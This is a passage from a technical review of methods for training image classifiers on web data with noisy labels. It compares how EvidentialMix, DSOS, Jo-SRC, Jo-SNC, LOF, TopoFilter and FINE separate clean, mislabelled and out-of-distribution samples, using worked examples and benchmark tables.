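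Suppose a problem has 10 classes, and an image has evidence of 90 for the given label and none for the others. Then S = 100, the given label has a probability of 0.91 and each other class has 0.01. The squared error is 0.09² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.009, the variance adds about 0.002, and the loss is about 0.01. The table compares this with other amounts of evidence. Its last column shows the losses rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

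| Evidence | p_y | Loss | Rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for the given label | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 3 for the given label | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 5 for a wrong class | 0.07 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| 90 for a wrong class | 0.01 | 1.81 | 1.00 |

The method fits a mixture of 20 normal distributions to the losses of the whole training set. Distributions with a mean of at most 0.3 represent clean samples, those with a mean of at least 0.7 represent mislabelled ones, and the rest represent OOD ones. The method then assigns each sample to its most probable group. These thresholds make sense only if the losses are rescaled first, which the paper does not mention. On the raw scale, an image with no evidence has a loss of 0.98, which is above 0.7 and would count as mislabelled.

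EvidentialMix trains two networks. One uses the evidential loss and serves only to sort the samples. The other is the classifier, which trains in much the same way as DivideMix. The sorting network warms up for 30 epochs and the classifier for 10. After that, each epoch has three steps:

1. The mixture model divides the training set using the sorting network's losses.
2. The classifier trains on the clean samples with their given labels and on the mislabelled ones with guessed labels. It skips the OOD samples for that epoch.
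3. The sorting network trains on the whole set, with the classifier's predictions in place of the labels judged wrong.

The formula in the third step weights the classifier's prediction by the probability that the sample is mislabelled, so a sample judged OOD keeps its given label and the sorting network continues to train on it. The network might eventually memorise that label, and the image would then look clean. This had not happened on a large scale by epoch 100, halfway through the main training. Sachdeva and colleagues' histograms from that epoch still showed three groups of losses, whereas in DivideMix the losses of mislabelled and OOD samples overlapped almost completely.

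Sachdeva and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 in 20 settings, combining two proportions of bad samples (30% and 60%), five mixes of mislabelled and OOD samples, and two sources of OOD images. They compared it with DivideMix and with the method of Wang and colleagues, which gives less weight to samples far from their neighbours in feature space. The table gives the best test accuracy (%) during training with 60% bad samples.

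| Mislabelled / OOD | Source of OOD images | Neighbour-based method | DivideMix | EvidentialMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 60% | ImageNet32 | 87.7 | 92.5 | 91.2 |
| 0% / 60% | CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| 15% / 45% | ImageNet32 | 83.4 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| 15% / 45% | CIFAR-100 | 82.6 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| 30% / 30% | ImageNet32 | 81.2 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| 30% / 30% | CIFAR-100 | 80.5 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
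| 60% / 0% | none | 77.3 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| 60% / 0% | none (repeat) | 77.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

EvidentialMix came first in 17 of the 20 settings and DivideMix in the other three. Some of these wins are too small to mean much. The settings without OOD images appear twice in the benchmark, once for each source of OOD images, and the same method's two results differ by up to half a percentage point. EvidentialMix's largest lead over DivideMix was well above that variation, at 92.9% against 89.3%, with 30% OOD images from CIFAR-100 and no mislabelled samples.

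DivideMix did better than EvidentialMix with 60% OOD images from ImageNet32, even though it gave every one of them a label from CIFAR-10. Those images apparently did little harm, so there was not much to gain from finding them. The neighbour-based method did worse as the share of mislabelled samples rose, which is what one would expect of a method that plays down suspicious samples and never relabels them. (Sachdeva and colleagues had to write their own version of it, because the original code was not public.)

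### DSOS puts uncertain predictions at the top

Albert and colleagues argue that the evidential loss is poorly suited to web noise because it gives middling values to any sample with an uncertain prediction, not just to OOD samples. In the first table, weak evidence for the right class gives a rescaled loss of 0.32 and weak evidence for a wrong class gives 0.61, and both fall in the range meant for OOD samples.

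Their own method, DSOS, first averages the prediction with the given label: m_k = (p_k + y_k)/2. The score is the collision entropy of this average,

score = −log(m_1² + … + m_K²)

If the prediction is certain and matches the given label, the average of the two has nearly all its weight on one class and the score is close to 0. If the prediction is certain but differs from the label, the weight splits evenly between two classes and the score is −log(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.693. If the prediction is uncertain, half the weight is on the given label and the other half is spread over many classes, which gives a higher score.

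Expanding the squares shows how the DSOS score relates to EvidentialMix. The sum inside the DSOS logarithm is (1 + 2p_y + C)/4, and the squared error in EvidentialMix's evidential loss is 1 − 2p_y + C. More agreement with the label (higher p_y) lowers both scores, but more certainty (higher C) raises the squared error and lowers the DSOS score. From lowest to highest, the squared error therefore orders the samples clean, OOD, mislabelled, while the DSOS score orders them clean, mislabelled, OOD.

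DSOS treats every sample with a score below 0.693 as clean. It then fits the remaining scores with a mixture of two beta curves, a flexible family defined on the range from 0 to 1. The curve at lower scores represents mislabelled samples, and the one at higher scores represents OOD samples. The next table gives scores for 10 classes. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the other classes share the remaining probability equally.

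| Prediction | Score | Side of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the given label | 0.10 | clean |
| 0.6 for a wrong class, 0.4 for the given label | 0.54 | clean |
| 0.4 for the given label | 0.693 | on the cut |
| 0.9 for a wrong class | 0.78 | bad |
| 0.1 for every class | 1.12 | bad |

From the formula, a sample counts as clean exactly when 2p_y + C is greater than 1. Suppose the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.4 and each of the other nine classes 0.067. Then C = 0.2, and the sum is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, exactly at the cut. The labelled class is six times as probable as any other, but DSOS would flag the sample as bad if the prediction were slightly less certain. With 100 classes, the limit on the labelled class's probability is nearly the same, at 0.41. Clean samples that are hard for the network to classify can easily fall below this limit.

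The cut can also err in the other direction, by counting mislabelled samples as clean. If all the probability lies on the given label and one rival, 2p_y + C equals 1 + 2p_y², which is always greater than 1. DSOS then counts the sample as clean, however much of the probability is on the rival. The birds labelled "dog" in the previous section, with predictions of 60% bird and 40% dog, would have a score of 0.54 and count as clean. Real predictions usually leave a little probability for other classes, which pushes samples with very certain predictions of another class back above the cut, as in the fourth row. Still, the cut seems badly suited to errors that always go from one class to the same other class. Albert and colleagues flip labels at random in their CIFAR-100 experiments, so they do not test this.

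### The trade between the two orders

Albert and colleagues compared the scores on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the samples were mislabelled and 20% were OOD images from ImageNet32. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling each kind of sample from the other two. It includes a variant of DSOS that uses Shannon entropy, the more usual measure of how spread out a distribution is.

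| Score | Clean | Mislabelled | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 95 | 87 | 81 |
| Evidential loss | 93 | 90 | 75 |
| Shannon entropy of the average | 91 | 81 | 94 |
| Collision entropy of the average (DSOS) | 93 | 85 | 92 |

Collision entropy scores 17 points higher than the evidential loss on OOD samples and 5 points lower on mislabelled ones. Each score does worst on the kind of sample it places in the middle of its scale, where that kind overlaps with the kinds on both sides. Collision entropy is more sensitive to high probabilities than Shannon entropy, which helps it separate mislabelled from clean samples, but it does slightly worse on OOD ones. Plain training loss is still the best of the four scores for finding clean samples.

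As the first section showed, a score can do well in both of the last two columns without telling mislabelled from OOD samples. The table does not give the AUROC between these two kinds, but a lower limit can be calculated from the OOD column, an average in which clean samples count for three quarters and mislabelled ones for one quarter. Even if collision entropy ranked every OOD sample above every clean one, it would have to rank OOD above mislabelled samples in 68% of pairs to reach 92%. Likewise, the limit is 60% for the evidential loss and 48% for the training loss, so the training loss may do no better than guessing.

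Better OOD detection justifies losing a few points on the other samples when most bad samples are OOD, as in mini-WebVision. The loss would not be justified on Clothing1M, where hardly any bad samples are OOD.

EvidentialMix performed well on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Albert and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with four mixes of noise. The table gives the best test accuracy during training, in per cent.

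| OOD / mislabelled | Ordinary training | EvidentialMix | DSOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 63.7 | 65.1 | 70.5 |
| 40% / 20% | 58.9 | 55.7 | 62.5 |
| 60% / 20% | 46.0 | 28.5 | 50.0 |
| 40% / 40% | 41.4 | 24.2 | 43.7 |

In three of the four settings, EvidentialMix did worse than training with no noise handling. With 40% of each kind of noise, its accuracy at the end of training was 1.6%, close to the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Albert and colleagues ran it with their own training settings, and better tuning might have prevented the collapse. But someone training on a new web crawl wouldn't know the right settings either.

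Part of DSOS's lead comes from mixup, which trains on blends of two images and by itself raised accuracy in the mildest setting from 63.7% to 66.7%. The steps that use the detector's output (new labels for mislabelled samples and softened labels for OOD ones) added about 3 points. DSOS also needs an extra term in the loss to get certain predictions. This term rewards confidence during the warm-up, when Albert and colleagues found it especially important. When 80% of the samples were bad, the mixture model could no longer find a separate group of mislabelled samples, so DSOS used a fixed cut-off instead.

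### Consistency between two views of an image

Certainty can also be measured indirectly, by changing the image slightly and checking whether the prediction changes. *Jo-SRC* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses this to sort the samples that have already failed a test of agreement. It makes two views of each image with different random changes, such as crops and flips. A sample counts as mislabelled if the network's top class is the same for both views, and as OOD if it differs.

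The test is based on the idea that small changes to an image easily change the top class of an uncertain prediction, but not of a certain one. Suppose the network gives an image 0.35 for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog" in one view, and 0.31 and 0.36 in the other. The top class changes, so the image counts as OOD. If the probabilities for "cat" are 0.9 and 0.8, the image counts as mislabelled and gets a label close to "cat". The test needs no cut-off because it only checks whether the top classes match. But it detects instability, and a stable prediction can still be uncertain. For example, an image that gets 0.2 for "cat" and less than 0.1 for every other class in both views counts as mislabelled, even though the prediction is very uncertain.

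Yao and colleagues measured how well the test works on CIFAR80N-O, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the last 20 classes serve as OOD images and some labels in the other 80 classes are wrong. Precision is the share of samples flagged as OOD that really are OOD. All figures in the table are percentages. The second column gives the share of OOD samples among all the bad samples, which is the precision you would expect from picking bad samples at random.

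| Wrong labels in the 80 classes | OOD share of bad samples | Precision, best epoch | Precision, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 55.6 | 59.5 | 54.4 |
| 50%, random | 33.3 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| 80%, random | 23.8 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| 40%, to similar classes | 38.5 | 64.0 | 45.4 |

Yao and colleagues take these figures as proof that the selection works, but with random wrong labels the certainty test was hardly better than random picking. The comparison is slightly unfair to the certainty test, because some clean samples fail the agreement test and end up in the pool, which lowers the precision. But its advantage at the end of training was still at most about 5 points in the first three rows. It did much better on labels confused with similar classes, at least at the best epoch.

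With 20% random wrong labels, Jo-SRC nevertheless reached 65.8% test accuracy, against 29.4% for ordinary training. Most of this gain came from the agreement test, since training only on the samples it judged clean gave 57.1%. Adding the mislabelled samples raised accuracy to 61.3%, adding the OOD samples raised it to 63.1%, and adding a consistency loss term raised it to 65.8%. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method can tell mislabelled samples from OOD ones. In the CIFAR-100 tests of Albert and colleagues, Jo-SRC beat ordinary training by 3.7 points with 20% of each kind of noise, but scored 8 points lower than ordinary training with 60% OOD and 20% mislabelled samples.

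The consistency term can also reinforce mistakes. It rewards matching predictions for samples judged clean or mislabelled and different predictions for those judged OOD. If a mislabelled cat image is judged OOD because the predictions for its two views happen to disagree once, the term will then push those predictions further apart.

The successor to Jo-SRC, called Jo-SNC, drops this reward for disagreement. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, also change how the method chooses samples:

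- A sample can now count as clean on the strength of its neighbours. It passes if its own prediction agrees well enough with the label, or if its 10 nearest neighbours in feature space all carry the same label and agree with it well enough on average. This can rescue clean samples whose own predictions are poor.
- The OOD test uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions instead of comparing the top classes. Sun and colleagues argue that the old test fails late in training, when the predictions for the two views converge.
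- Each class has its own cut-offs, which follow the average scores of its samples during training. Sun (2022), in *PNP*, had criticised earlier three-way methods for relying on thresholds that need tuning for every dataset.

Sun and colleagues describe the divergence as a relaxed form of the old test, but it can miss images that the old test would flag because it measures how much the probabilities change, not whether the top class changes. If an image gets 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" in one view and the reverse in the other, the top class changes but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the predictions are 0.6 and 0.4 in one view and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other, the top class stays the same but the divergence is 0.09. Two identical flat predictions have a divergence of zero, so an image with a stable but uncertain prediction is still classified as mislabelled.

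*Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* proposes another way to close this gap, called RSS-MGM. The method still compares top classes, but it relabels a sample that passes this comparison only if the largest logit, averaged over the two views, exceeds the second largest by a set margin. Otherwise it discards the sample, so a stable but uncertain prediction no longer leads to a new label. The table compares test accuracy on CIFAR80N-O, in per cent.

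| Wrong labels in the 80 classes | Ordinary training | Jo-SRC | RSS-MGM | Jo-SNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 29.4 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| 50%, random | 13.9 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| 80%, random | 4.2 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| 40%, to similar classes | 22.3 | 53.0 | 59.8 | 62.6 |

Both newer methods beat Jo-SRC throughout, and by a wide margin where Jo-SRC was weakest. RSS-MGM trained for 300 epochs and the other two for 200, so the small differences between the newer methods are weak evidence that either is better. On mini-WebVision, where the noise is real, Jo-SNC reached 82.6%, against 77.3% for DivideMix with the same type of network.

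Sun and colleagues also switched off parts of Jo-SNC to see what each contributes. With 50% random wrong labels, going back to the old OOD test, which compares top classes, lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 61.4%, and dropping the neighbour rule lowered it to 60.9%. Replacing the cut-offs for each class with a fixed schedule lowered it the most, to 59.9%. With 40% of labels moved to similar classes, the fixed schedule lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 57.7%, while the old OOD test lowered it by only 0.4 points. The choice of cut-offs therefore affected accuracy more than the choice of consistency measure.

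Another of their experiments suggests that sorting the bad samples contributes little by itself. Without consistency terms in the loss, training on the clean samples alone gave 56.1% accuracy, and using the mislabelled and OOD samples as well gave 56.8%. Adding the three consistency terms raised accuracy to 62.9%. Sun and colleagues also report that Jo-SNC had a better F1 score for OOD detection, which combines precision and recall, than Jo-SRC in all the noise settings they plotted.

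### Out-of-distribution images that resemble a known class

All these methods assume that the network's predictions are uncertain for images from outside its classes. That is plausible for a lighthouse in a set of animal pictures, but much less so for a leopard. A network trained on cats, dogs and eight other classes, none of them felines, may well give the leopard a probability of 0.9 for "cat". If the given label is "dog", the leopard's DSOS score is 0.78, the same as for a real cat labelled "dog". The leopard is then treated as mislabelled and relabelled "cat". The evidential loss leads to the same mistake if the network outputs strong evidence for "cat". Comparing views does too, since a leopard still looks like a cat after a crop or a flip.

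If the leopard's given label is "cat", it is mistaken for a clean sample instead. This is probably the more common case on the web, because a search for "cat" is more likely to return a leopard than a search for "dog" is. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* gives leopards and Pallas's cats labelled "cat" as examples of OOD noise, and notes that models sometimes fail to distinguish OOD samples from clean ones. *Visual Out-of-Distribution Detection in Open-Set Noisy Environments* calls this kind of noise asymmetric and finds that it makes OOD samples much harder to identify, because they share misleading features with some of the harder clean images. Test sets that inject random outside pictures with random labels contain few such cases, so they probably overstate how well detectors based on certainty work.

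Part of the problem is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from every logit changes nothing. A probability of 0.9 for "cat" means that "cat" fits much better than the other classes, not necessarily that it fits well. *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025) therefore trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. All of these classifiers can reject the same image, which softmax does not allow. This should help with an image that is only slightly more like a cat than like anything else. It is less likely to help with the leopard, whose features may be so close to those of cats that the cat classifier accepts it too.

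Memorisation also causes false certainty. Sun and colleagues found that during ordinary training on CIFAR80N-O, the network increasingly predicted the given labels of both mislabelled and OOD samples. An image of a lighthouse labelled "frog" may get an uncertain prediction after the warm-up but a confident "frog" much later, when it looks clean by every measure in this section.

The final classifier's accuracy may not reveal these errors, because the usual test set contains only the known classes. A network that classifies every leopard as a cat loses no accuracy on that test. Feng, Sebe and colleagues recommend also testing whether the trained network can recognise OOD images, because accuracy only partly measures how well it has withstood the noise.

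## Neighbours and density in the classifier's own features

The scores so far use only the network's output. A typical network for CIFAR-10 reduces 512 features to ten logits, and Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, suspect that this loses information that could help find wrong labels. They instead look at where the samples lie in feature space.

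A sample's position in feature space can show whether its nearest neighbours share its label and whether it lies in a dense region. Suppose a network has learned good features for ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A cat labelled "cat" lies among many other cats, most of them labelled "cat". A cat labelled "dog" lies in the same dense region, but its neighbours have a different label. A lighthouse labelled "frog" resembles none of the classes, so one would expect it to lie outside the dense regions. Together, label agreement and density should separate clean, mislabelled and OOD samples. In practice, many methods mix the two, and low density has proved an unreliable sign of an OOD sample.

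### The local outlier factor

Wang and colleagues, whose method was the neighbour-based baseline in the EvidentialMix benchmark, look for bad samples with the local outlier factor (LOF). This older algorithm compares the density around a sample with the density around its neighbours. A fixed distance limit would work badly because some classes are more spread out than others. With d(x, o) as the ordinary distance between samples x and o, the calculation has four steps:

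1. Find k-dist(o), the distance from each sample o to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Compute the reachability distance from x to each of its k nearest neighbours, reach(x, o) = max(k-dist(o), d(x, o)). All samples well inside o's neighbourhood count as equally far from it, which smooths out small differences.
3. Compute the local density of x, lrd(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, o) over the k neighbours).
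4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the sample's own: LOF(x) = (average of lrd(o) over the k neighbours) / lrd(x).

A sample inside an even cluster has a local outlier factor (LOF) of about 1. If a sample x has an average reachability distance of 4 and its neighbours all have a local reachability density (lrd) of 1, then lrd(x) = 1/4 = 0.25 and LOF(x) = 1/0.25 = 4.

Wang and colleagues apply LOF to the feature vectors just before the last layer, separately for the samples with each label, and set k to half the number of samples with that label. After the two initial epochs, they repeat the detection every 10 epochs. They add up each sample's LOF values from all rounds so far, so that one odd round matters less, and scale the sum to a score between 0 and 1. They treat a sample with a score above 0.5 as bad.

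The calculation uses only samples with the same label, so it doesn't measure whether a sample lies in a dense region of the whole dataset. A cat and a lighthouse are both outliers among images labelled "dog", so the score flags both without distinguishing the mislabelled cat from the out-of-distribution lighthouse. It also doesn't suggest a new label for the cat.

The network still trains on flagged samples, but weights each one by 1 minus its score. An extra loss term pulls clean samples with the same label together and pushes them away from clean samples of other classes and from flagged samples. This should make the next round of detection easier. It could also entrench mistakes: if the detector wrongly flags a clean sample, the loss pushes it away from its class, and it looks even more like an outlier in the next round.

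The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the training images with OOD ones. With no bad samples, their network reached 84.9%.

| Replacement images | Ordinary training | LOF method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet32 | 58.6 | 79.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.4 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10 images with heavy random noise | 62.0 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images with 75% of the area blacked or whited out | 57.4 | 74.5 |
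| CIFAR-10 images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | 56.9 | 77.3 |

When 40% of the samples were mislabelled instead, the method reached 78.2%, almost the same as with OOD images, as one would expect from a score that treats both kinds of sample alike.

The evidence on detection itself is limited. Wang and colleagues plot the share of bad samples that the detector finds in each class, which rises during training, but they give no numbers. They also do not report how many clean samples the detector flags, which matters because a detector that flagged every sample would find all the bad ones.

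Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter, using 40% OOD images from CIFAR-100. The full method reached 79.3% accuracy, which fell to 70.3% when the detection ran only once. Accuracy fell to 76.0% when flagged samples had zero weight in the classification loss, and to 74.5% when they had full weight. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop with zero weight to clean samples near the boundary between classes, which are especially informative but which the detector flags by mistake. Removing the flagged samples and also dropping the extra loss term gave only 68.4%. Much of the gain therefore comes from reshaping the features, so the final accuracy is a poor measure of how well LOF would work as a detector on its own.

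### Neighbours that vote on the label

Nearest-neighbour voting addresses the first question by finding the k samples closest to a given one, from any class, and counting their labels. The table shows invented results for ten neighbours.

| Sample | Labels of its ten neighbours | Share with the given label | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | 8 cat, 1 dog, 1 frog | 0.8 | 0.8 (cat) |
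| Cat labelled "dog" | 8 cat, 1 dog, 1 frog | 0.1 | 0.8 (cat) |
| Lighthouse labelled "frog" | 2 frog, 2 ship, 2 truck, 1 airplane, 1 bird, 1 deer, 1 horse | 0.2 | 0.2 (three-way tie) |

The shares play the same role as the predicted probabilities in the previous section. The share with the given label measures agreement, and the largest share measures certainty. The vote also gives the right new label for the mislabelled cat. But it doesn't use density, so even if the lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours are all far away, only their mixed labels indicate that it is out-of-distribution.

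Voting works well against random errors because the wrong labels are spread over many classes. It is less reliable when they all fall in one class. Suppose 40% of all cats are labelled "dog" and a cat's neighbours are all cats. With ten neighbours, "dog" outvotes "cat" in 17% of cases and ties in another 20%. With 50 neighbours, "dog" wins in only 6% of cases. Using more neighbours averages out the noise, but the added neighbours are further away. If the training set has only 20 images of a rare breed of cat, at least 31 of the 50 neighbours of each image must be something else.

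*Learning from Noisy Data with Robust Representation Learning* (Li, Xiong and Hoi, 2021) proposes RRL, which combines neighbour voting with features trained to resist wrong labels. RRL maps the images into a low-dimensional space and shapes that space with a contrastive loss. It then averages the network's prediction for an image with the soft labels (class probabilities) of its neighbours. It keeps the given label if the average supports it well enough, and replaces it if another class has a very high score. Images that meet neither condition contribute only to the part of the training that needs no labels. This suits OOD images, but mislabelled images with an unclear vote are treated the same way.

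MOIT, the method in *Multi-Objective Interpolation Training for Robustness to Label Noise* (2020), also estimates a soft label from the features and treats a sample as clean if the soft label agrees with the given one. All other samples become unlabelled data for semi-supervised training, in which the network learns from its own predictions. MOIT therefore splits samples into only two groups, even though its tests include web noise. It could use the votes in the table above to distinguish the lighthouse from the mislabelled cat, but it does not use them for that.

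### Keeping the largest connected group

A vote sees only a sample's immediate surroundings. TopoFilter, the method of Wu and colleagues, also uses the shape of the whole class:

1. Link every sample to its four nearest neighbours in feature space, whatever their labels.
2. For each label, remove all samples with other labels, along with their links.
3. Keep the largest group of samples that are still connected to one another, directly or through other samples.
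4. From what is left in all classes, remove any sample that shares its label with fewer than half of its 32 nearest neighbours.

A cat labelled "dog" usually lies among correctly labelled cats. Once step 2 removes those cats, it has no links left, or links only to a few other mislabelled cats. Step 3 then drops it because the true dogs form a larger group. But a single chain of links between the two groups would make step 3 keep all these mislabelled cats. Step 4 guards against this, since most neighbours of a mislabelled cat still have the label "cat".

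The network trains only on the samples that pass, and the selection repeats every five epochs as the features improve. Wu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the selected samples are purer than the full set and include a large share of the clean ones. The proof covers two classes with fewer than half of the labels wrong in each. It also assumes that errors don't depend on what an image looks like and that each class forms one connected region. Web-crawled data probably violates both assumptions. The proof also doesn't cover OOD samples, because it considers only flipped labels.

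The next table gives the test accuracy (%) that Wu and colleagues measured with wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "LOF method" is Wang and colleagues' method, which Wu and colleagues ran themselves.

| | CIFAR-10, random 40% | CIFAR-10, random 80% | CIFAR-10, pairflip 40% | CIFAR-100, random 40% | CIFAR-100, pairflip 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.8 | 42.0 | 84.9 | 50.4 | 42.3 |
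| LOF method | 83.7 | 38.0 | 85.0 | 51.2 | 43.5 |
| TopoFilter without step 4 | 86.0 | 43.0 | 85.4 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| TopoFilter | 87.2 | 45.7 | 87.9 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Step 4 adds between 1 and 5 points, so connection alone is not a strict enough test. Wu and colleagues report the purity of the selected samples only as curves, which show that it stays high during training.

In the first column, the LOF method gains just 2 points over ordinary training, whereas it gained 16 points in the original paper with the same share of random errors. The gain is probably smaller mainly because ordinary training did much better here, at 81.8% instead of 62.4%. Wu and colleagues used clean validation images to choose the best epoch for every method, so ordinary training could stop before memorisation did much harm. The two papers also used different networks, but the comparison still suggests that much of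 the original gain was protection against late memorisation, which early stopping can also provide. The test had no OOD images, so it does not show how the LOF method would compare on them.

### Alignment with the main direction of a class

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, need no neighbours at all. For each label, their method FINE finds the direction in feature space along which the samples with that label are strongest, then checks how well each sample lines up with it. If z is a sample's feature vector, written as a column, the calculation starts from the matrix

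Σ = sum of z zᵀ over all samples with the label

The main direction u is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. A sample's score is (u · z)², the squared length of its projection onto u. For each label, FINE fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats samples as clean if they probably belong to the distribution with the higher mean.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose 60 dogs and 40 cats are labelled "dog", all feature vectors have length 1, and the vectors for each species point in a single direction. If the two directions are at right angles, u coincides with the dogs' direction, so the dogs score 1 and the cats 0. If the directions are only 60° apart, the cats shift u about 20° towards their own direction, so the dogs score 0.88 and the cats 0.59, a much smaller gap.

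Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how far u can move away from the direction of the clean samples. The limit is tighter when there are fewer bad samples for each clean one and when the two groups' directions are closer to perpendicular. FINE can therefore work despite a lot of random label noise, because the mislabelled images come from many classes and their features point in different directions. If most images with a label came from a single wrong class, u would follow that class and FINE would keep the wrong images.

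Kim and colleagues measure detection with the F-score, counting clean samples as positives. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels. In the second row, the average feature vector of the class replaces the main direction. The last row is the F-score of a detector that accepts every sample, if exactly the stated share of labels is wrong.

| | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise |
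|---|---|---|---|
| FINE | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Average vector instead of u | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Accepting every sample | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The F-score of 0.92 is hardly better than the score without filtering, so the results under heavier noise are much stronger evidence that FINE works. The F-score is also a poor guide to the final classifier's accuracy. At 50% noise, using the average vector gave an F-score of only 0.49 but a test accuracy of 86.0%, close to FINE's 87.2%.

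Kim and colleagues also used FINE in place of the loss in DivideMix. On CIFAR-10 with 90% random noise, this raised the best accuracy from 76.0% to 90.5%. In the other eight tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it changed accuracy by at most 3 points. On mini-WebVision, accuracy was 77.3% either way. They had to use smaller batches there and could not tune the settings, so they expected better results later. So far, the only large gain is on random noise, which does not resemble the noise in web crawls.

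FINE does not separate mislabelled from OOD samples either, because a cat and a lighthouse that are both labelled "dog" can both align poorly with the main direction of the dog class. Comparing each sample with the main directions of the other classes might help, as the cat should align well with the cat class and the lighthouse with no class. *LNL+K* (2023) makes part of this comparison. It assumes the source class of the errors is known, and subtracts a sample's alignment with that class from its alignment with the class it is labelled as. The lighthouse would then score near zero, between the dogs and the cats, but the method fits only two groups and so has to assign the lighthouse to one of them.

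### Dense clusters of wrong images and rare groups of right ones

*Deep Learning Classification with Noisy Labels* (Sanchez, Guis and colleagues, 2020), a review, describes density-based detection as assuming that clean samples are in the majority and form dense clusters. Bad samples can form clusters too, which Wu and colleagues give as a reason why outlier detection is unreliable. Such clusters seem especially likely on the web, where a search for "jasmine" can return many pictures of the same cartoon character.

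Suppose 1,000 images carry the label "jasmine", and 100 of them show the character. These lie in a tight cluster, and their distance from the plants is three times the typical reachability distance among the plants. With k = 10, all the neighbours of a cartoon image are other cartoon images, so its LOF is about 1 and it looks perfectly normal. With k = 500, as Wang and colleagues would set it, only about a fifth of its neighbours are cartoons. All 100 cartoon images then have a density of about 1/3, because each has to reach out to the plants to find 500 neighbours, while the plants have a density of 1. The LOF is

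(0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1) / (1/3) = 2.6

Here the detector finds the cluster of cartoons only with the larger k, although Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work on outlier detection, describe their score as insensitive to k.

If the 100 cartoons were instead 100 correctly labelled pictures of an unusual variety of jasmine, forming a similar cluster at the same distance, their LOF would also be 2.6. The other methods can't tell the two groups apart either. A vote among ten neighbours accepts both, because all the neighbours have the label "jasmine". TopoFilter drops both if they are cut off from the main group. If a chain of links connects them to it, both stay, because step 4 finds only matching labels around them. FINE rejects both if they point away from the main direction. So a method that removes dense clusters of OOD images will tend to remove rare groups of clean images as well.

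One response is to treat samples outside the main cluster less drastically. CurriculumNet, one of the methods in the review by Sanchez and colleagues, splits each class into three clusters, trains on the largest first, then adds the other two at half weight. Deep Self-Learning, also in the review, represents each class by several typical samples instead of a single centre, so an unusual variety could have its own representative. But either approach would also let in some of the cartoons.

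The experiments on TopoFilter and FINE give little evidence of how often these failures occur. Most of them use flipped labels, which create no clusters of out-of-distribution images. The tests on Clothing1M and mini-WebVision measure only the final classifier's accuracy.

The two papers also disagree about how much the number of neighbours matters for TopoFilter. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy changed little over a wide range, while Kim and colleagues call the method sensitive to these settings under severe noise. Both may be right, since Wu and colleagues varied the settings with at most 60% of the labels wrong. In Kim and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 with 80% random noise, TopoFilter reached 46.8% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for ordinary training and 69.4% for FINE.

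### Features that have learned the wrong labels

All of these methods take their features from a network that trains on the noisy labels. Wu and colleagues illustrate how this affects the features using CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. Mislabelled samples are isolated among samples of their true class when the network is trained on the original, correct labels, but this isolation is much less clear when it is trained on the flipped labels.

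The last layer helps to explain why. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant. To predict "frog" for a lighthouse, the network must either change those weights, which would affect all other images too, or move the lighthouse's feature vector to where "frog" has the highest logit. Memorisation therefore tends to move a bad sample towards the class of its wrong label. Its neighbours are then correctly labelled frogs, so a neighbour vote agrees with its label and its loss is low, as for a clean sample. It might still lie near the edge of the frog region, in which case the error would remain detectable from the geometry for longer than from the loss.

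Training on wrong labels affects the features as well as the last layer. FINE, which Kim and colleagues present as a way to avoid the last layer's bias, therefore only partly avoids the effect of wrong labels. The usual protection is to start selecting samples early, before the network has memorised many wrong labels, and then to train mainly on the selected samples. TopoFilter does both, but its first selection still depends on the features learned during warm-up.

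Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise TopoFilter and FINE for relying only on imperfect features. Their method, Jo-SNC, uses neighbours only to accept extra clean samples. This rule requires good features, so Jo-SNC also trains its features with a contrastive loss that needs no labels.

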